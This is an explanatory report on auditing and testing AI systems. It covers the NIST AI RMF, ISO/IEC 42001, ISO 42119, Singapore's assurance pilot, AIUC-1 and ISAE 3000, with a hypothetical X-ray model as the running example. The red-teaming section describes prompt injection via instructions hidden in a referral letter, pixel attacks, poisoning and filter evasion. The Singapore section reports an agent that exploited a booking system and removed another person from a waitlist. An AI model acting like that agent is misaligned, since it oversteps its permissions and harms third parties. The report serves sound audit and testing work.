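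Much of this overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, and a crosswalk maps one document to the other, but the AI RMF puts more emphasis on testing. Measure is the largest of its four functions, with 22 of the 72 subcategories, while ISO's main control on verification and validation is a single sentence. An auditor will find more questions to ask about testing in the AI RMF, but a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 must meet that standard's requirements.

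### Profiles and the Playbook

A profile adapts the framework to a particular purpose. In a use-case profile, an organisation selects and interprets the framework's outcomes for one application, and NIST gives hiring as an example. A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity common to many industries, such as the use of large language models. An organisation can also write a current profile, describing how it manages AI risks now, and a target profile, describing what it wants to achieve. It can then list the work needed to close the gaps between the two.

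Comparing the current profile with the target profile is structured like an audit, with the target as the criteria and the current profile as the findings. But the same organisation writes both profiles, and NIST prescribes no template, so a vendor that wants a short list of gaps can set a modest target.

The AI RMF Playbook, an online companion to the framework, gives suggested actions for each subcategory, along with further reading and questions the organisation can answer in its records. NIST invites organisations to borrow as many or as few suggestions as they like, and describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps" to follow in full. For MEASURE 1.1, the Playbook suggests defining acceptable limits for the system's performance and what to do when it goes outside them, but does not specify what those limits should be.

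### Review, independence and the decision to proceed

None of the 72 subcategories contains the word "audit", though several describe work that an auditor would recognise. GOVERN 1.5 calls for ongoing monitoring and periodic review of the risk management process, with clear roles. The organisation decides how often to hold the review. For this subcategory, the *Govern* chapter of NIST's Playbook mainly suggests ways to monitor systems and respond to incidents.

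Other parts of the chapter come closer to auditing. NIST suggests that an organisation define the role of its AI audit function, if it has one, and put testing under different managers from development. In some companies the testers report to a risk department or directly to executives, which makes it harder for a project team to ignore them. Some industries go further and use "lines of defense", with separate teams for development, risk management and auditing. A ten-person firm can't do that, but NIST suggests an alternative called "effective challenge", in which experts question important design decisions and have enough authority to change them.

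MEASURE 1.3 is the framework's most direct statement on independence. It calls for regular assessments that involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, "and/or independent assessors". Because of the "and/or", an engineer from another team in the same company is enough, although ISO would class that engineer's work as first-party.

NIST's *Measure*, another Playbook chapter, partly makes up for this. It suggests checking whether the people who test and oversee a system have the independence, standing and resources to do so, and whether the testing process gives anyone an incentive to find risks. To check this, an outside auditor could ask the X-ray vendor whether its testing team has ever delayed a release.

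Self-assessment has some advantages. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another US agency, collected public comments on holding AI developers to account. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) reports that many commenters favour self-assessment, ideally based on the AI RMF, and notes that a company has better access to the relevant material than outsiders do. NTIA also considers independent evaluation important and expects that it will often start from the company's own assessment. On that view, the AI RMF prepares an organisation for an audit but does not replace one.

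Any later auditor will depend on the organisation's records. MEASURE 2.1 calls for the organisation to document its test sets, metrics and details of its testing tools, so that someone else could repeat the measurement. The NIST Playbook adds, under MEASURE 1.1, that the organisation should record the metrics it considered but did not use. An auditor could then see whether a vendor had calculated five measures of accuracy and published only the most flattering. MEASURE 1.1 itself calls for documentation of any risk that the organisation will not or cannot measure, so the auditor can see which risks the test results do not cover.

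NIST has not settled on a format for such records. It has published a first public draft of a standard for documenting datasets and models, as part of a project it announced in March 2025. It intends to submit the standard to the private-sector bodies that write voluntary standards.

MEASURE 2.13 calls for organisations to evaluate whether their measurements work. Suppose the vendor reports each month what share of confirmed cancers the model flagged. Hospitals usually confirm a cancer by biopsy, and if doctors order biopsies mainly for patients whose scans the model flagged, the cancers it missed will not enter the figures until those patients return with symptoms. The reported share could therefore be high even if the model missed many cancers. An assessor applying MEASURE 2.13 could ask the vendor to follow a random sample of cleared patients for a year or two. NIST suggests reviewing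 whether the chosen metrics help to identify and remove errors, and warns that a metric may reflect factors unrelated to its target. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires methods that ensure valid results, but NIST makes checking the metrics a separate task.

The results inform MANAGE 1.1, the decision on whether the system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on this function, recommends formally weighing the risks against the benefits and notes that AI may be the wrong solution. MANAGE 1.1 does not specify who should decide, but GOVERN 2.3 makes executives responsible for such decisions.

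The first draft of the framework recommended that, ideally, an independent third party or experts who had not been front-line developers evaluate whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, according to a passage quoted in comments from BSA, a software industry association. The final version keeps similar wording for regular assessments in MEASURE 1.3 but not for the decision to proceed. A vendor can therefore follow the text and still let the executive who promised the product to customers approve its release.

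MANAGE 1.4 may be more useful to the hospital. It calls for the vendor to document the risks that remain for buyers and users after risk treatment, and NIST suggests a procedure for disclosing them. A vendor that did both would tell the hospital about the old scanners before the sale.

### From an outcome to an audit question

MEASURE 2.3 calls for an organisation to measure a system's performance and demonstrate it for "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". Before an assessor could say whether the X-ray model achieves this outcome, they would have to settle which version they are assessing, which measure of performance matters, what level is good enough and what makes test conditions "similar" to those in the hospital.

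Other subcategories help fill the gaps. The vendor's work under MAP 1.1 should describe the intended setting, its work under MAP 1.5 should state its risk tolerance, and its records under MEASURE 2.1 should contain the test results. If the hospital's 90% rule sets the required level, the auditor checks whether the current version flagged at least 90% of confirmed cancers on scans like those this hospital takes.

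Suppose 160 of the 200 scans in the hospital's own test came from new machines and 40 from old ones, about the mix the hospital uses. The model flagged 151 of the 160 scans from new machines (94%) but only 33 of the 40 from old ones (82.5%).

One assessor concludes that the vendor has achieved the outcome, because the test matches the hospital's mix of machines and the overall rate of 92% is above 90%. A second assessor wants at least 90% on each type of machine, because each patient is scanned on only one. With only 40 scans from old machines, the 95% confidence interval for that group runs from about 68% to 91%, so the second assessor concludes that the vendor has not demonstrated adequate performance on old machines. A stricter assessor might also reject the overall figure, because its interval extends down to 87%. At a measured rate of 92%, the hospital would need roughly 870 confirmed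 cancers to raise the lower end to 90%.

The framework supports both of the first two readings. NIST states that accuracy measurements "may include" separate results for different segments of the data, which permits the second assessor's approach without requiring it. The Playbook, which is also optional, gives more support to the second assessor, because in it NIST recommends that measurement go beyond averages to "pockets of failures" where the consequences could be significant.

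The Playbook's questions won't resolve the disagreement. Many begin with "To what extent", and one concerns the justification for the chosen metrics. A vendor answers such questions with an explanation, which an assessor may find more or less convincing.

The assessors could avoid the problem by agreeing, before they see any results, on a target profile that specifies the test set, the groups of scans and the threshold. Their conclusion would then be about criteria that the hospital or the vendor chose, and anyone relying on it would need to see those criteria. Similarly, when a company advertises its "alignment" with the AI RMF, a buyer should ask which subcategories it chose and what level it set for each, since NIST lets users select among them.

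### Profiles for generative AI and critical infrastructure

In July 2024, NIST published its Generative AI Profile, which applies across sectors to systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile defines risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions under each of the four functions. It contains more than 200 actions across twelve categories of risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One category is confabulation, NIST's word for false content that a model presents with confidence. If the hospital used a language model to draft radiology reports, an invented finding would fall into this category.

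The profile gives an assessor more specific material than the general framework does, but its actions are still suggestions, and a company can skip any of them without failing a requirement. The actions outnumber the framework's subcategories by almost three to one, so a small company has a lot to sort through before it can start.

A second profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, is at a much earlier stage. NIST released a concept note for it in April 2026. *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST's main page on the subject, describes the aim as guiding operators towards specific practices to consider when they use AI. The concept note is a plan for the profile, so an auditor of a power company can't yet use the profile as criteria.

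NIST is developing security guidance separately. In January 2026, it held a workshop on a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which combines the AI RMF with the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, as the National Law Review explains. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, focusing on agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. Comments are open until 18 December. An assessor could use the classification to check whether a vendor's security tests under MEASURE 2.7 missed a known kind of attack.

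### The revision of the AI RMF

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary*, the revision must remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST lists a revised version as in progress and does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

The order affects the three subjects unequally. The 2023 text never uses the terms "misinformation" or "climate change", although MEASURE 2.12 covers AI's environmental impact. Diversity, equity and inclusion appear in the title of a whole category, GOVERN 3, and GOVERN 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk. An assessor who uses GOVERN 3.1 as a criterion today may find that the next version omits it.

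The revision could also go beyond these deletions. NIST had already planned a formal review by 2028. Under its numbering scheme, a minor revision would be version 1.1 and a major one version 2.0. The Playbook will change after the framework does.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that US agencies have used "super intelligence" in place of "AI" since an executive order of September 2026, and that the legal definition is unchanged. NIST has renamed its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) to match, but the page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

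For now, version 1.0 is still the version to assess against. A contract or audit report that cites "the NIST framework" should give the version number, especially because some statutes reward companies for using the framework. Otherwise, the vendor and the hospital could be holding each other to different versions a year into a three-year contract.

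## The case for testing the system itself, phase by phase

A hospital that buys an X-ray model needs to know how many cancers it will miss. A certificate for the vendor's management system doesn't contain that number, and a vendor can follow the AI RMF without disclosing it. Professional AI testers therefore want an audit to start by running the model, recording what it does and comparing the results with what the hospital needs.

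Insurers have their own reason to favour testing, since they pay when an insured system does harm. They usually set prices from past claims, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this won't work for AI agents. The length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims came from much weaker agents than the ones companies use now. The paper proposes that insurers use performance test scores as a substitute for the missing claims history. It also recommends red teaming, which means attacking a system to find how it fails, and "chaos testing", in which engineers break parts of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. Several of the authors work for insurers or brokers and would gain from a market for insuring agents.

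Insurers that only ask clients about their AI governance would be relying on impressions, and Trout and colleagues cite two surveys that cast doubt on such impressions. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys had different respondents, so the gap is suggestive at best.

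Even so, Trout and colleagues want insurers to ask about an organisation's governance and its staff's knowledge of AI, as well as test its systems. Testing one client's agent also can't reveal how many other clients depend on the same model. Three providers supply the models for over 80% of deployments, and a fault in one model could produce claims from all its users at once.

### Seven phases and the records they leave

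NIST's *Appendix A* divides test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) into four stages. During design, testers check the assumptions behind the system, its data and its planned measurements. During development, they validate and assess the model. During deployment, they check that the system works in production, alongside other software and with its real users. During operation, they monitor and retest the system, track incidents and look for behaviour nobody designed.

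NIST says that the people who verify and validate a system should ideally not be the ones who test and evaluate it. NIST's *Audience* (2023) adds that, as a best practice, the people who build and use a model should be separate from those who verify and validate it. A vendor that followed both suggestions would have one group build the model, another run the tests and a third decide what the results establish.

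An auditor can divide the four stages into seven phases, each of which produces its own records. The table matches those records to the clauses and controls in the Bureau of Indian Standards' text of ISO/IEC 42001 and to the subcategories in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). The matches are based on the wording of the two documents and have no official status. A record may satisfy only part of the requirement it is matched to.

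| Phase (NIST stage) | What testers do | Record | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI RMF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and context (design) | Turn the intended use into requirements that a test can fail | Specification, test plan | 4.1, 6.1.4, A.6.2.2 | MAP 1.1, 1.5, 1.6, 2.3 |
| Data checks (design) | Check the origin, labels, overlap and coverage of data | Data description, results of checks | A.4.3, A.7.2 to A.7.6 | MAP 2.3, MEASURE 2.1 |
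| Model evaluation (development) | Run the model on data it has not seen | Scores, with model version, test set and metric | 9.1, A.6.2.4 | MEASURE 2.1, 2.3, 2.5, 2.9, 2.11 |
| Adversarial testing (development, deployment) | Attack the model, then the whole system | Attack log, fixes, repeat attacks | 8.3, A.6.2.4 | MEASURE 2.6, 2.7, 2.10 |
| Integration and user testing (deployment) | Try the system on site with its users | Pilot report, results of user tests | A.6.2.4, A.6.2.5, A.8.2 | MAP 3.4, 3.5, MEASURE 2.2, 2.3 |
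| Release decision (deployment) | Compare all results with the release criteria | Signed decision, list of accepted risks | 6.1.3, A.6.2.5 | GOVERN 2.3, MANAGE 1.1, 1.4 |
| Monitoring and re-testing (operation) | Track errors, changes and complaints, and test again | Event logs, incident files, new results | 8.2, 9.1, 10.2, A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8, A.8.3 | MEASURE 2.4, 3.1, 3.3, MANAGE 4.1, 4.3 |
| Leadership, competence, reporting of concerns | No test | Interviews, training records, files of concerns | 5.1, 7.2, A.3.3 | GOVERN 2.2, 2.3, 4.1 |
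| Pass mark, sample size, attack strength | Choose a value | Test plan | No value given | No value given |

### Specification and data checks

Testing starts with a requirement that the system could fail to meet. NIST's example of a system requirement, under MAP 1.6, is that "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". A tester can't test that as written. For a model that drafts radiology reports, the tester might turn it into a rule that no draft contains another patient's name or date of birth, and search 10,000 drafts for violations.

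Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that a development process cover testing requirements, the planned means of testing, release criteria and the approvals needed at each stage. An auditor should check the dates on these documents, because if a vendor wrote its 90% criterion after seeing a result of 92%, the model could not have failed the test.

MAP 2.3 calls for organisations to consider construct validation, which means checking whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose the vendor labels its test scans "cancer" or "clear" according to what a radiologist wrote at the time. The model's score then measures its agreement with radiologists, including their mistakes. To measure how well the model detects cancer, the vendor needs biopsy results, or follow-up of patients who had no biopsy.

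Testers also look for overlap between the training data and the test data. One patient may have had three X-rays in a year. If two of them are in the training set and the third is in the test set, the model may recognise the patient's ribs or pacemaker, and its score will be too high. Testers therefore have to divide the data by patient as well as remove duplicate images. They also look for mislabelled scans, missing age groups and scanner types that the hospital uses but the vendor never sampled.

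These checks produce a description of the data. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that it cover where the data came from, when they were last changed, who labelled them and how, what biases they may contain, and how the vendor prepared them. Annex A has five controls on data, while none of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories deals with data quality alone, and MAP 2.3 mentions data selection only as one of several considerations. An assessor who works only from the subcategories could spend days on test scores and very little time on the scans behind them.

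### Model evaluation

In this phase, testers run the model on unseen data and calculate how often it is right. They have to choose a metric, and Annex B gives the F1 score as an example. F1 combines recall, the share of actual cancers that the model flags, with precision, the share of its flags that are actual cancers. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the test set holds 200 scans with cancer and 1,000 without. The model correctly flags 184 of the scans with cancer and wrongly flags 100 of those without. Recall is 92%, precision is 184 out of 284, or 65%, and F1 is 0.76. Suppose the hospital then uses the same model to screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. At the same error rates, the model flags 92 of the people with cancer and 990 of those without. Recall is still 92%, but precision falls to 8.5% and F1 to 0.16.

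The two calculations use the same model and differ only in the proportion of healthy people. A criterion such as "F1 of at least 0.7" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the mix of patients, and an auditor who finds an F1 score without the underlying counts should ask for them. Annex B recommends that assessments reflect real operation and use as closely as possible, which would favour the second calculation for a screening programme.

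According to the guidance, some assessments may also require deliberately using bad data. A tester might blur the scans or crop off the top of the lungs, then record whether the model rejects the scans or labels the lungs clear with high confidence.

MEASURE 2.5 and MEASURE 2.6 use stronger language than Annex A. MEASURE 2.5 calls for the vendor to demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and to document how far the results extend beyond the conditions in which it was developed. MEASURE 2.6 calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and can fail safely. Neither document answers the statistical question of how much a finite set of tests can demonstrate.

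### Red teaming as an audit activity

A red team might alter a few pixels of an X-ray to make the model miss a tumour. If the hospital uses a language model to draft reports, the team might hide an instruction in a referral letter and see whether the model follows it. Some teams create attacks by hand, while others use a second model to generate thousands of them.

Neither the controls in Annex A nor the subcategories of the AI RMF mention red teaming. MEASURE 2.7 calls for organisations to evaluate and document security and resilience, and a red team's report is an obvious way to do that. Under Annex B, organisations should identify threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from the model's answers. A vendor could identify both threats on paper without trying either attack on its system.

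Clause 8.3 is more useful to an auditor because it requires an organisation to verify that its risk treatments are effective. If the vendor's treatment plan relies on a filter to catch hidden instructions, the auditor can ask how the vendor knows that the filter works. The vendor would find it hard to answer without having tried to get past the filter.

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the system misbehave. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that this rate describes a single session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an attack that failed once can succeed when repeated. Srivastava and colleagues suggest running the exercise repeatedly to get a rough benchmark.

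The success rate also depends on how many attempts the team makes. Suppose a hidden instruction works 3% of the time. A team that tries it once per letter reports a success rate of about 3%. If the team can try 50 times per letter and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%. The 78% figure is more relevant if an attacker can send as many letters as they like. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the AI RMF indicates which figure a vendor should report.

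A red team's work can serve as audit evidence only if the log records the exact prompts or images, the model version and its settings, the number of attempts at each attack, and the rule for counting a success. The log should also show what the vendor fixed and whether the fix worked when the team tested it again. A successful attack is then strong evidence because the auditor can examine the failure directly, but a campaign that found nothing is much weaker evidence because the team may have lacked skill, time or access to the model.

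The auditor also needs a sensible pass criterion, which is difficult to write. Almost every language model would fail a rule of "no successful attacks", because skilled attackers nearly always find an attack that works. Requiring only that "the vendor has considered the results" would rule out almost no models. A workable criterion might name the unacceptable outcomes, such as another patient's data appearing in a report, and set the number of attempts the system must withstand.

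### Integration, release and monitoring

A model that did well in the vendor's laboratory still has to be tested in the hospital. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 recommends that organisations plan for differences between the environments where a system is developed and deployed. The hospital's software may compress images before the model processes them, or display the model's warning on a screen that nobody watches at night. Testers therefore run the complete system on site, ideally alongside the existing process before anyone relies on it.

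Users are part of this test. The vendor could check whether radiologists interpret the model's output correctly by having them read the same scans with and without the model and counting the cancers they miss each way. Under MEASURE 2.2, evaluations with human subjects should protect the participants and represent the relevant population. If only senior radiologists take part, the results may not hold for a junior doctor on the night shift.

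For the release decision, someone compares the existing test results with the release criteria, without running a new test. Under Annex B, these criteria can include required metrics, user testing and sign-offs. The most informative record is often the list of exceptions, which shows which criteria the model missed, who accepted the shortfall and why. An auditor should also confirm that the hospital is using the version the vendor tested, because the results don't cover a model that engineers changed after the final test.

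After release, a system's performance can change because the system keeps learning from the data it processes, or because it stays the same while the world around it changes, which engineers call drift. In data drift the inputs change, for instance when the hospital buys new scanners. In concept drift the correct answer changes, as when doctors revise the definition of a suspicious nodule.

These two causes require different repeat tests. Rerunning the model on its old test scans can show whether an update has damaged it, but a change in the hospital's circumstances can only be detected with recent, labelled scans. If the hospital has changed scanners and the vendor reruns a frozen model on the old scans, the vendor will get 92% again and learn nothing about how the model performs on the new images. An auditor who sees "re-tested quarterly" in a plan should ask which of the two tests the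 vendor runs.

Event logs make some of this possible. A.6.2.8 requires an organisation to decide when to keep them, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. Annex B suggests recording the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any outputs outside the intended range. Logs alone don't show missed cancers, so hospitals also need a way to report them to the vendor, which A.8.3 requires.

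### Requirements without tests, and tests without requirements

Some requirements have no corresponding test. Clause 5.1 requires top management to demonstrate leadership and commitment. Clause 7.2 requires the organisation to determine what competence people need and ensure that they have it. A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with an AI system. Annex B recommends that this process allow confidential or anonymous reports, protect people from reprisals, and give qualified staff the power to investigate. An auditor could submit a dummy report to see whether it reaches anyone. To find out whether a worried engineer would dare to use the process, the auditor would have to ask people, and even that might not be enough.

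These requirements also affect the tests. If an engineer knows that the model fails on scans from old scanners but is afraid to mention it, the rest of the team may not think to include those scans in the test set. The model will then pass, and the auditor will have no failed result to question.

Every test needs numbers, but neither document sets a pass mark, a number of scans, a confidence level or a minimum effort for a red team. For chest X-rays, the vendor currently usually chooses these numbers.

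### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

ISO and IEC are writing a separate series on how to test AI. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (November 2025) gives requirements and guidance for applying the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software-testing standards to AI. Testers start from the risks of the system and its development, then choose test practices and techniques to suit them. For example, if an X-ray model might miss cancers on images from old scanners, they would test it on images from those scanners.

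In *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), the certification firm SGS calls this part an overview that lays the groundwork for more specialised guidance. Part 3, which had reached a final draft in 2026, covers the analysis used in verification and validation. According to ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), its methods include simulation and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check whether a system has a given property. Part 8 will deal with generative systems that respond to prompts.

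Part 7, on red teaming, was still at an early stage when SGS wrote in January 2026. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025) describes a planned scope that includes terms, objectives, routes of attack, and methods for planning and carrying out assessments. A shared method would help an auditor compare two red teams. Because the guidance is meant to suit any technology, it seems unlikely to specify how many attempted attacks a report-drafting model should withstand.

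The series could give A.6.2.4 some of the technical content it lacks. If a vendor names Part 2 as its testing method, the auditor has a detailed text to check the testing against. ISO/IEC 42001 predates the series and does not require its use, so the vendor again decides whether to use it, unless a customer requires it by contract.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

Singapore has tried to develop test methods by testing systems that people already use. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the pilot. About half of the participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places.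 The applications included a tool that summarises medical reports at Changi General Hospital, an airport chatbot, and an assistant for investigating money laundering.

Each pair of participants had to make four choices. They first picked the risks that mattered most. For the hospital's tool, these were errors in extracting facts and in recommending follow-up for individual patients. They then chose a metric. For the airport chatbot, one metric was the share of refused questions that it should have answered. For a tool that screens job candidates, the tester compared outcomes by sex and race.

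The third choice was the test data, which the AI Verify Foundation divides into four kinds. Testers used benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts, mainly for general risks such as toxic content. Most testers relied on data made for the particular application, drawn from old records or written by a language model. Some added red teaming, and others simulated unusual but innocent situations. For example, the testing firm Resaro took 100 ordinary queries for the money-laundering assistant and introduced missing values, numerical mistakes and logical errors.

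Last, testers chose who or what would judge the answers. They used a language model in 14 of the 17 cases and human reviewers in 13, so many cases had both. In ten cases they used fixed rules, which suit tasks such as checking an extracted date. A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply but makes mistakes, so the foundation recommends checking its grades against those of human experts.

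The foundation found that no participant had a suitable test set ready, so someone had to create one. An auditor who receives a polished test set should therefore ask who made it and from what. The foundation also found that looking only at final outputs may not be enough. One tester examined the search step of an investment research assistant separately from its answers, which can show whether a wrong answer came from retrieving the wrong document or from misreading the right one.

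Sixteen of the 17 applications in the pilot were already live, according to the AI Verify Foundation, although seven of them were in beta or open to a limited group of users. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether an outside tester can stop a bad release. Its main aim was to record emerging practice, so it shows which methods testers found workable but not which ones catch the most faults.

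IMDA used the results in its voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

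In October 2026 IMDA released a second kit, for agents. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports a case that shows why agents need different tests. An agent asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place could have recorded a success. Testers using the new kit also examine which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, and whether it kept within its permissions. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists the four steps as identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and logs, and continuing to monitor and retest.

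On the same day, IMDA named the first five testing firms accredited under a new programme of the AI Verify Foundation. The foundation evaluates a firm's technical competence, operations and finances. Accreditation lasts one year and covers specific kinds of testing, so a hospital would have to check that a firm is accredited for the kind it needs. All five firms had been testers in the pilot, whose participants had called for an accreditation scheme. This overlap is natural in a small field, but it means the first firms to qualify came from the group that helped shape the idea.

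### AIUC-1 and the insurers' model

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents and publishes a standard for them called AIUC-1. The standard combines organisational requirements with technical tests. At least once a quarter, outsiders attack the agent, look for false answers and check how it uses other software. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, a certifier visits once a year and doesn't have to run the system.

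US insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity, then a new technology. Trout and colleagues want standard-setters to do the same for AI agents by writing prescriptive standards and accrediting third-party auditors. Insurers could then use a client's audit report to speed up their own assessment, and might eventually refuse to cover an agent without one.

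The best argument for the insurance model is that an insurer loses money on agents it wrongly judges safe, so it has a financial reason to want accurate tests. But an insurer that caps or excludes the worst losses has less reason to test for them. Trout and colleagues themselves recommend excluding some risks that insurers can't yet carry, such as losses from a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model. A hospital relying on an AIUC-1 certificate should therefore ask which attacks the testers ran and what failure rate they accepted.

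### Why a matched row is not an equivalence

A vendor that sells in several markets may face ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and European product rules together, and it won't want to test its model three times. Crosswalks between the documents are meant to reduce this repetition. To make one, an analyst splits each document into single requirements, labels each by topic, and pairs those that deal with the same thing. NIST publishes crosswalks between the AI RMF and international standards. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that Singapore has mapped the eleven governance principles behind its sandbox to both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001.

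An auditor can use a crosswalk to find related requirements in different documents, but it doesn't establish that meeting one requirement meets the other. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) argues that crosswalks between individual controls are incomplete and sometimes misleading, because the documents differ in legal status, in how they define risk and in what they govern.

A.6.2.4 is the closest match for MEASURE 2.5, since both concern validation. But A.6.2.4 is worded as a duty to document, while MEASURE 2.5 calls for a demonstration. A vendor with a thorough test plan but no results yet could satisfy the wording of A.6.2.4 and would fall short of MEASURE 2.5. Another vendor with an excellent one-off trial at three hospitals but no defined procedure for testing the next version could show that its current model meets MEASURE 2.5 and still receive a nonconformity under A.6.2.4.

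A better crosswalk would match MEASURE 2.5 to several provisions, adding A.6.2.5, on requirements before deployment, and Clause 9.1, on valid results. MEASURE 2.5 also calls for documenting the limits of the evidence. The closest ISO text is the guidance on A.6.2.7, which lists technical limitations among the things documentation "can include". Because that guidance is optional, even the four provisions together don't quite cover MEASURE 2.5.

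Paraphrase can introduce further errors. Dhiman describes ISO/IEC 42001 as requiring an impact assessment when a system has a high potential impact. Clause 6.1.4 contains no such limit, although Annex B lets an organisation define when an assessment is needed. A vendor relying on Dhiman's summary might judge its appointment-scheduling tool to be low-impact, skip the assessment, and then have to explain the omission to an auditor who works from the clause.

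Dhiman proposes that auditors and assessors share evidence but reach separate verdicts. The vendor would store one record of its test on 200 scans, including the model version, the counts and where the scans came from. An ISO auditor could use that record to check whether the vendor followed its own procedure. An AI RMF assessor could use it to judge whether the model works in conditions like the hospital's, and might reasonably reach a different verdict.

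## The case for formal assurance, and where technical audit plans fall short

An insurer that never saw the hospital's tests of the X-ray model has to take the 92% figure on trust. Accountants face the same problem when investors rely on a company's figures, as do safety engineers when the public has to trust a reactor's control software. Both professions hold that a test gives outsiders assurance only after an independent party draws a conclusion from it under known rules.

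An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't meet this need because conformity with the standard does not validate a system's technical safety or security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026, *CEDAR-42001*).

### The five elements of an assurance engagement

The accountants' rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The standard covers assurance on subjects other than past financial results, such as a company's sustainability report or its compliance with a law. The subject can also be a system or a process, which could include an AI model. The standard calls each such job an engagement and the person who carries it out the practitioner. Practitioners need not be accountants, but they must follow rules on ethics and quality control at least as demanding as the accountants' own.

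An assurance engagement needs three parties, an appropriate subject, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence and a written report. The responsible party answers for the subject, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users rely on the practitioner's conclusion. For the X-ray model, these could be the vendor, an outside firm and the hospital. The vendor may hire the firm and be one of the users, but it can't be the only user. The firm can't take either of the other roles. The users and the responsible party may belong to the same organisation, as when a company's board wants assurance about a department's work.

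The subject of an assurance engagement must be identifiable, and practitioners must be able to evaluate it consistently. The IAASB separates the subject (how well a model finds cancers) from information about it (the vendor's statement that the model finds 92% of them). In an attestation engagement, someone else measures the subject, and the practitioner concludes whether the resulting information contains a material error. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also measures the subject. An engagement can cover part of a larger subject, such as the model's results on new scanners, but the practitioner should then consider whether the vendor has left out a more important part with worse results.

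The practitioner has to check that the criteria pass five tests:

- Relevant criteria produce information that helps the users make decisions.
- Complete criteria omit nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions.
- Reliable criteria let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances.
- Neutral criteria are free from bias.
- Understandable criteria produce information that the users can follow.

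The users must also be able to see the criteria. A criterion such as "the model performs acceptably" would fail, because the IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations. *The five elements*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, explains that criteria may come from a law or regulation, or be designed for particular users. Practitioners can normally presume that criteria from a law or a recognised expert body are suitable if they are relevant to what the users need to know.

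Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. The practitioner must consider evidence that contradicts the vendor's claim as well as evidence that supports it, and must ask the vendor to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. The practitioner must also decide which errors are material, meaning they could reasonably influence the users' decisions. Several errors that are each too small to matter may be material together.

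Finally, the practitioner writes, signs and dates a report. It names the criteria, summarises the work, explains any significant limits on the measurement and keeps the conclusion separate from any recommendations. If the vendor's statement is sound apart from one important error, the practitioner gives a qualified conclusion, which contains the words "except for". If an error undermines the whole statement, they give an adverse conclusion. If they lack evidence on something equally serious, they disclaim, meaning they give no conclusion.

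### Reasonable and limited assurance

A practitioner can never rule out reaching a wrong conclusion. In a reasonable assurance engagement, they reduce that risk to an acceptably low level and then give a positive opinion, for example that the vendor has fairly stated its detection rate "in all material respects". In a limited assurance engagement, they accept a higher risk, do less work and report only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. They must also tell readers in the report that this assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

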